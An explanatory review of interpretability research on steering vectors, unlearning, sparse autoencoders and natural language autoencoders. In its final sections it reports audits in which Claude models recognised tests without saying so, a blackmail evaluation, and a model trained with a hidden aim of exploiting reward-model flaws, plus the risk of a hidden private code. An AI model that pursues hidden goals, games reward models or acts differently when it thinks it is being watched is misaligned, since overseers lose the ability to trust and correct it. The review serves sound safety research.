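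Kozlowski and colleagues then moved the input vectors of single words. When they moved "winter" towards "beautiful" and asked the model whether it associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel", "kind" became more likely. They repeated this for every pair of scales and found that moving a word along one scale shifted its rating on the other roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two scales' directions.

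The geometry explains part of this. Each push was 35% as long as the word's own vector, so at a cosine of 0.3 it also moved the word along the second scale by about a tenth of the vector's length.

These results seem to conflict with the low-rank study of interventions, which found that overlap is an unreliable guide to how one behaviour affects another. The results may differ because the researchers changed different things. Kozlowski and colleagues edited a single word's vector before the first layer, then asked about that word's meaning. The effect of an intervention on a broad behaviour such as deception depends much more on how later layers process the change.

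Separating related directions can also make them worse measures of meaning. A transformation called whitening makes the directions in a model's vocabulary less correlated, which reduces side effects. But when Kozlowski and colleagues applied it, the match between the model's scales and people's ratings fell by about 20%. Some of the overlap had therefore helped the directions measure meaning.

The side effects were strongest in the smallest of the three Gemma 3 models, the 1B, where the most closely aligned pairs changed the answers by an average of 10 percentage points. The effects were smaller but still substantial in the 12B and 27B models. Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters also showed a link between cosine and side effects, though it was somewhat weaker.

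Because the Gemma models belong to one family, comparing them gives better evidence about the effect of size than comparing Pythia-70M with Gemma 2 2B. The results suggest that larger models may have fewer side effects of this kind. However, the comparison covers only the unintended changes. If larger models respond less to any push on a word's input vector, the intended change would shrink too. For example, if the unintended change fell from 10 points to 5 while the intended change fell from 40 to 20, selectivity would not improve.

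### Are larger models easier to steer?

Steering can also fail to change the behaviour it targets. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* examines this problem in Llama 2 7B Chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each behaviour, the steering vector was the average difference in activations between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not.

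Steering was more reliable when the differences within individual pairs of answers pointed in similar directions. If two pairs differ by (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), the average difference, (0.95, 0.05), describes both well. If they differ by (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), the average is (0.1, 0.3), which has a cosine of only 0.32 with either. Steering along this average would approximate both changes poorly.

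Steering also worked better when the two groups of activations were further apart along the steering vector. The study concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

The same study compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to build the vectors. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. A vector's success in producing the target behaviour therefore doesn't show that it is the only direction that would. Two vectors that are equally good at making a model more agreeable, for example, could have very different effects on its honesty.

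That study used one model, but *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) compared five sizes of Pythia on 23 concepts, each with two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia, and hot or cold. For each concept, Billa applied the model's output head directly to activations from earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens. A concept counted as steerable if this produced the correct answer for more than 10% of the prompts at some layer.

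The idea behind this rule is that a steering vector works by making certain output tokens more likely, which it can do only if the concept's direction is aligned with the part of the output head that produces those tokens. A trained probe is a poor substitute for checking this alignment. In Gemma 2 2B, probes classified the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect.

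Billa also measured how much steering increased the probability of the intended answer:

| Pythia model | Steerable concepts | Average increase in the target's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 160M | 5 of 23 | 1.1 percentage points |
| 410M | 6 of 23 | 3.8 percentage points |
| 1B | 7 of 23 | 2.2 percentage points |
| 2.8B | 9 of 23 | 3.0 percentage points |
| 6.9B | 9 of 23 | 3.7 percentage points |

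The number of steerable concepts rose with model size, though it levelled off after 2.8 billion parameters. This is evidence against the assumption that larger models are harder to control. The effect of steering varied less regularly with size and was largest in the 410M model.

The count is also indirect, since it depends on the logit lens and not on whether steering succeeded. Across concepts, logit-lens accuracy correlated with the steering effect at 0.86 in the 6.9B model, so it was a good guide there, but at only 0.42 in the 160M model.

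Part of the increase may be due to larger models' greater accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, Billa rarely found the right answer with the logit lens on prompts that the model got wrong. A larger Pythia model that answers more prompts correctly would therefore have more "steerable" concepts, even if its concepts overlapped as much as a smaller model's.

Success on the target does not measure selectivity, because a larger model could respond more strongly to steering and also have more side effects. Billa measured some side effects by computing the KL divergence between a model's predictions with and without steering on 50 unrelated prompts. The divergence is zero when the predictions stay the same and grows as they change.

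In Gemma 2 2B, steering between continents raised the probability of the target answer by 19.8 percentage points, while steering between "mammal" and "bird" raised it by 13.2 points. The continent vector also disturbed unrelated text about six times as much, with a divergence of 0.059 compared with 0.010. Longer steering vectors generally caused more disturbance, with a correlation of 0.96 between length and divergence.

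Unrelated prompts can show that steering disrupts the model in general, but they are unlikely to reveal effects on related concepts, where Kozlowski and colleagues found the largest effects. Billa also compared this disruption with the steering effect in only one of the Pythia models, so the results do not show whether steering becomes more selective as models grow.

### Does entanglement cause the damage?

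All these experiments intervene on models as they are, so they cannot show what would happen if the same concepts were less entangled. Wybitul and colleagues tested this by training six models that differed in how well they separated biology from other subjects. They then tried to remove the models' knowledge of biology. This is called unlearning, and it often damages other knowledge.

Each model had 254 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia, where biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text. In every layer, the researchers set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons for biology. During part of training, biology articles could change only this subnetwork. They also switched the subnetwork off for a tenth of the other articles, so that the model would learn to handle them without it. The researchers trained the six models this way for the last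 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps.

To check that this had separated the subjects, Wybitul and colleagues represented each test article as one point. They averaged its final-layer activations over all its tokens and scaled the result to length one. They then compared the cloud of biology articles with the cloud of other articles, using the Variance Entanglement Score from the earlier unlearning study by Zhao and colleagues:

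entanglement = spread within the two clouds / separation between their centres

The spread is the average squared distance of the points from the centre of their own cloud, and the separation also uses squared distances. If the spread stays the same and the distance between the centres doubles, the score falls to a quarter.

The special training reduced the overlap, and two other measures of the distance between the clouds gave the same result. But most of the change occurred between the 40% and 60% models, so the six models fell roughly into a more entangled group and a less entangled one.

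The researchers applied three unlearning methods to every model, without giving the methods any information about the biology subnetwork. To make the comparison fair, they measured how much each model's loss on other subjects had risen when its loss on biology had risen by 0.4. At that point, the probability the model assigned to the correct next token in a biology article had typically fallen by about a third.

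| Unlearning method | How it removes knowledge | Damage to other knowledge in the most entangled model, compared with the least entangled models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Trains the model to predict biology text worse and other text well | About 4 times as much |
| RMU | Pushes activations for biology text towards random directions | About 4 times as much |
| Weight divergence regularization | Moves the weights away from their original values while training on other text | About 1.3 times as much |

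The last result is weak because the margins of error overlapped. RMU did very little damage to other knowledge in any model, so the fourfold difference is between two small amounts. One of the more entangled models, with 20% special training, also did about as well under RMU as the least entangled ones.

Knowledge close to biology was harder to protect. For articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, gradient ascent again did about four times as much damage in the most entangled model. The damage from weight divergence regularization followed the same order, though the errors overlapped. RMU showed no clear pattern.

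This is stronger causal evidence than earlier studies offered. Those studies changed the data or the unlearning method, either of which could affect the damage for reasons other than entanglement. Wybitul and colleagues kept both fixed and changed only the model. The damage fell in the models where the domains were further apart, and there is no obvious reason for that if entanglement made no difference.

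However, they acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than entanglement. The location of the knowledge is another likely difference, since the training method was designed to concentrate biology in a small part of the network. Knowledge in one place might be easier to remove even if its activations overlapped with those for other subjects. Separating the two explanations would require comparing models in which biology is equally concentrated but entangled to different degrees.

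All six models also had the same number of layers and the same width, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger models are easier or harder to edit. That would depend on whether their domains overlap more. The experiment deliberately created a large difference in overlap, and the differences that come with size could be much smaller.

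## Does an interpretation made in one place hold across the model's activations?

Researchers usually label a latent using one layer and a sample of texts, but they often rely on the label more widely. They may take an inactive latent as evidence that a concept is absent, or read a list of active latents as a summary of what the model represents. Either inference can be wrong even if the label fits every text in the sample.

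### One latent at several layers

Most sparse autoencoders (SAEs) cover a single layer, which makes it hard to tell whether a latent at layer 5 and another at layer 6 represent the same feature. In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) trained a single SAE on residual stream activations from all layers. Each layer's activation was a separate training example, so any latent could fire at any layer. Since information stays in the residual stream until something removes it, they expected a latent to switch on at one layer and remain active at later ones.

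A latent usually fired at only one layer for a given token, and the layer differed between tokens. For example, a latent for sport might fire at layer 3 on "goalkeeper" but at layer 5 on "match", whose meaning depends more on context. A researcher who looked only at layer 3 would see part of what the latent responds to and might label it too narrowly.

Lawson and colleagues measured this by dividing the variance of the layer numbers at which each latent was active by the variance for all latents together. Suppose a model has six layers with equal activity in each, which gives a total variance of 2.9. A latent that is equally active at layers 3 and 5 has a variance of 1, or 34% of the total. In the real models, mainly Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, the average share was between 54% and 88% and broadly rose with model size.

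This increase doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are more entangled. Entanglement involves different concepts, but a latent that fires at several layers may represent one concept in several places. Lawson and colleagues also found that adjacent layers had more similar activations in larger models. If two layers have almost the same activation, the same latents will fire at both.

Wider models also had larger dictionaries, because the number of latents was always 64 times the model's width. A larger dictionary increased the spread even for the same model. The result also depended on how the researchers compared layers. The share fell to around 40% when they first translated every layer's activations into a form closer to the final layer's.

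*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that layers repeat information. In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 9B, a linear function of the activation at one layer predicted much of the activation several layers later. Separate SAEs for the two layers therefore use many of their latents for the same information. Poduval and colleagues trained the later SAE only on the part that the earlier layer did not predict, and its latents overlapped less. In one comparison on Pythia-1.4B, the average of each latent's highest cosine similarity with another latent fell from 0.222 to 0.189. Adding up the latents found at every layer would therefore overstate how many features a model has.

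### Labels that work at one layer and fail at another

A method that produces good labels at one layer may not do so elsewhere in the same model. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write a label from a latent's direction, and rewarded labels that helped another model write text on which the latent fired strongly.

They evaluated the labels in three ways. First, they wrote ten new sentences from each label and counted how many activated the latent to at least half its known maximum. Second, they checked whether text written to fit the label activated the latent more, on average, than neutral text. Third, they steered the model with the latent and with two random ones, and a judge had to pick the output that matched the label, where guessing would succeed 33% of the time.

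| Model and layer | New sentences that activate the latent | Labels that pass the input test | Labels that pass the steering test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 46.1% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 54.5% | 84.3% | 72.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 10 | 53.6% | 82.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B, layer 22 | 26.6% | 51.0% | 38.3% |

The labels were about equally good at both layers of the 9B model, but much worse at layer 22 of the 27B model than at layer 10. The label writer for layer 22 was trained on half as many example labels, but this cannot fully explain the drop, because labels that GPT-5 wrote without this training dropped similarly, from 35.3% to 18.6% on the first test.

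Model size is only one possible cause of the difference. The 27B model's SAEs had about 131,000 latents, compared with about 16,000 for the 9B model, and the layers in the table are at different relative depths. He and colleagues also tested more layers of both models and found that label quality dipped near the middle of each and varied much more across layers in the 27B model. They suggest that larger models may differ in how finely they divide up concepts, but they did not test this.

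Low scores at layer 22 don't necessarily mean that its latents are entangled. A latent that responds to several unrelated things would be hard to label, but so would one that represents a single abstract idea. Either way, good results at layer 10 give little reason to trust the labels at layer 22.

### Texts that a latent misses

A latent can fire only on text about harmful requests and still miss many harmful requests. Common tests of labels rarely reveal this, because they often take their inactive examples from random text, which contains few harmful requests.

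Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for cases where a latent fails to fire on passages similar to ones that activate it. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated it and had the model write ten new passages of the same kind. A latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages on which it fires. The method does not use a label, so a badly worded label cannot lower the score.

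They tested it on an SAE with about a million latents, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Most latents scored well, but even among the 1,347 that were easiest to interpret, 82 (about 6%) fired on no more than half of the new passages, including 23 that fired on no more than a fifth.

The language model might have written passages that didn't match the originals, so human judges compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with passages that had activated it. They rated 79% of the 62 "indistinguishable" from the originals, close to the 83% for real activating passages. Only one seemed unrelated. The latents had therefore failed to activate on text that people would expect them to detect.

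One known cause of a latent failing to fire on text that fits its interpretation is absorption, in which a more specific latent fires in place of a general one. Overlap between directions barely predicts which latents fail this way, since the correlation between a latent's sensitivity and its highest cosine similarity with any other latent was 0.06.

Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. An average latent in the larger dictionaries thus missed about twice as many matching passages. Sensitivity also fell with dictionary size in smaller SAEs of seven designs, for both Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. At a fixed dictionary size, SAEs with more active latents had higher sensitivity. This agrees with the experiments by Peng and colleagues, in which allowing more active latents kept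 general latents from disappearing.

These averages cover only fairly common latents that need little context. Tian and colleagues left out any latent with fewer than 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens, and many that stopped firing when the researchers shortened the passages. These rules excluded 51% of the latents in the 65,000-latent dictionaries and 79% in the largest ones. A latent for a rare danger, or for deception that becomes clear only over a long conversation, would probably have been excluded.

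### Strange overlaps that recur across models

A label can also omit concepts that the latent affects. The directions for two apparently unrelated concepts can overlap, which might be an accident of training. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025) tested whether such overlaps recur in different models.

In SAEs for Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, they looked for pairs of latents with unrelated labels but a cosine similarity above 0.4. When they steered a model along one latent in a pair, its predictions shifted towards words associated with the other, and the shift was larger when the latents overlapped more.

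Many of these pairs appeared in both models. Gong and colleagues asked two language models to look for hidden connections in 459,229 shared pairs, and at least one found a plausible link in only 27.7% of them. One unexplained overlap was between places and data types in programming languages. Another was between Beethoven and words for frustration. Neither language model found a plausible link there, but the researchers suggest that texts about Beethoven often mention his suffering as he became deaf.

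Some of the remaining pairs may be related in ways that are hard to name. In another test, GPT-5-mini compared a high-overlap pair with a low-overlap pair, matched for label similarity. It chose the high-overlap pair as more related 64.3% of the time, against 50% by chance.

Gong and colleagues then tested whether the overlaps found in the small models could influence larger ones. They began prompts with short pieces of text that activate one latent and measured how often words for the other concept appeared among the model's 30 most likely next tokens. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct.

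| Target concept | Text for the target itself | Text for a strongly overlapping latent | Text for a random latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 37.2% | 28.2% | 24.5% |
| Numbers | 25.6% | 8.9% | 7.1% |
| Science | 67.3% | 48.2% | 42.2% |

Text for overlapping latents had a larger effect than random text, but only by two to six percentage points. Several other concepts showed no clear transfer. The researchers also steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B with vectors based on tokens that activate the overlapping latents. After adjusting the strength, they succeeded more than 95% of the time for some concepts. This result is weaker evidence about overlap, because in the small models the effect of such vectors hardly depended on how much the latents overlapped.

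At the ICLR 2026 conference, Gong and colleagues concluded that superposition in language models is "NOT random". The evidence supports this for some overlaps, but a dictionary of 32,768 latents contains about 537 million pairs, so some will match across models by chance. Models that learn from similar text may pick up the same weak associations. An odd response in a latent may therefore reflect something the model has learned, in which case removing it from the label as noise would make the label less accurate.

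### The part of an activation that no latent explains

Even perfect labels for all the active latents would not describe the SAE's reconstruction error, because no latent represents it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated what this error contains.

A linear function of the activation can predict about half of an SAE's error. A comment on the LessWrong post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* summarises the researchers' explanation: the predictable half contains features that the SAE has not learned, while the SAE introduces the other half.

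A simple case shows why a missing feature would leave a predictable error. Suppose the model represents a feature along direction u, at right angles to all the others, and the SAE has no latent for it. For an activation x, the error then always includes

(u · x)u

which doubles whenever the feature's strength doubles. Now suppose the SAE does have a latent for the feature, but the latent stays off until the feature reaches a strength of 0.5. The error grows until the feature reaches that strength and then suddenly drops, and no linear function can follow such a jump.

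If this explanation is right, a larger dictionary could recover some of the predictable half but would not necessarily reduce the rest. Engels and colleagues reduced the unpredictable half only very slightly by searching for better latent values for each activation. Using the output of an SAE at an earlier layer reduced it more, so latents at one layer can supply some of what is missing at a later one.

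The size of an SAE's reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much it affects the model's predictions. The multi-layer SAE that Lawson and colleagues trained on Llama 3.2 3B left 30% of the variance unexplained, and the one for Gemma 2 2B left 21%. Yet replacing activations with their reconstructions raised the loss by 0.35 in Llama and by 1.48 in Gemma. Gemma's smaller error either contained more of the information used for its predictions or disrupted its later layers more.

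Poduval and colleagues found a similar mismatch in Pythia-1.4B. Their SAEs captured less of the variance than ordinary SAEs (78–86% compared with 82–90%), but preserved the model's predictions better when each SAE received normal activations. When the earlier SAEs' reconstructions were passed on to the later ones, Poduval's SAEs preserved predictions better only if at least 160 latents could be active. Someone who compares SAEs only by variance explained could therefore choose the one that loses more of the information the model uses.

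### Describing a whole activation in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation in ordinary text instead of a list of latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA uses two altered copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to recreate the activation.

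The researchers measure success as the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation.

At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input. The researchers first train both copies on text summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, which brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to good reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to use those descriptions. The final scores are between 0.6 and 0.8.

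This training rewards accurate reconstruction, whether or not the description is true. The two copies could develop a private code that looks like English. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reordered the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the audits found

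Anthropic used NLAs to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the reply began. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found prompts that had been translated into English but were paired with replies in the original language.

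In another case, a calculation tool returned 492, but the model correctly answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before using the tool. A separate analysis with SAE latents supported this.

NLAs also produced evidence that models recognise tests without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that descriptions showed signs of this on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if at least one description mentioned a test, so the 26% doesn't measure how much of the time the model considered itself under test. If the descriptions were independent, a rate of 0.6% per description would be enough to produce that figure. The contrast with real conversations is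 more informative, as is the finding that more realistic test prompts tended to lower the rate.

The method can also miss what a model states openly. In a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected Claude's suspicion that it was being tested less often than Claude stated it in writing. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response, but descriptions of tokens right next to the written statement did not mention a test either.

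The clearest comparison between NLAs and SAEs comes from an auditing game in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden aim of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained the model to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. This aim led to dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, and those with other tools in less than 3%. The SAE had latents for some of the habits but none for the idea of exploiting reward models, so it could not be used to identify what connected the habits.

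However, the NLA had an advantage because it started as a copy of the altered model. Its verbaliser already contained some information about the hidden aim and could have drawn on that instead of the activation. Differences between layers suggest that the activation mattered too. Explanations from an NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while those for a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned only particular habits. It is therefore still necessary to check more than one layer when using NLAs.

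### Are the descriptions true?

An NLA can describe combinations of concepts that no dictionary contains, because it does not need a separate latent for each concept. But its descriptions often include false statements. For a passage about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the passage never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that a statement was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of nearby tokens. The rate of false statements stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

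Overlap between related concepts may be one reason. If an activation points along the direction for one Korean king, and the description names another king whose direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the first, the reconstructor could still recover 0.8², or 64%, of the activation's squared length from the wrong name. Consistent with this, removing false but related statements harmed reconstruction more than removing false and unrelated ones, although the effect was noisy.

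Researchers can check the verbaliser's statements about the text by reading the text, but its statements about what the model believes or intends are much harder to check. The verbaliser may also infer things that the activation does not contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

The descriptions are also incomplete, since a score of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower score than those for two smaller Claude models but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions contained known information. The three NLAs had different amounts of training, so these results are weak evidence about the effect of model size. An NLA also generates hundreds of tokens about each activation, so describing every token of a long conversation is impractical.

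One way to test a description is to edit it. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse and changed the related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model along the difference between the two outputs. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time, which is evidence that the description had captured a plan. But some of the new lines were garbled, and the researchers applied the edit as an ordinary steering vector, which can change concepts other than the one named in the text.
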